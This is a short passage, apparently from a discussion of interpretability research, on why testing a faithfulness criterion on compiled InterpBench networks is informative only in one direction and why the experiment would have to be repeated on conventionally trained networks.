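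If a criterion failed on such simple networks, researchers would have little reason to trust it to measure rules in larger ones. Success would be harder to interpret, because a compiled network may keep its rules much more neatly separated than a network that learned from data. Geng and colleagues note that the InterpBench models lack the full complexity of the mechanisms language models learn, and their faithfulness scores were wrong more often on the real language models. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the experiment on networks that learned their rules through ordinary training, after confirming by intervention that the networks follow the intended rules and not a shortcut that gives the same answers.
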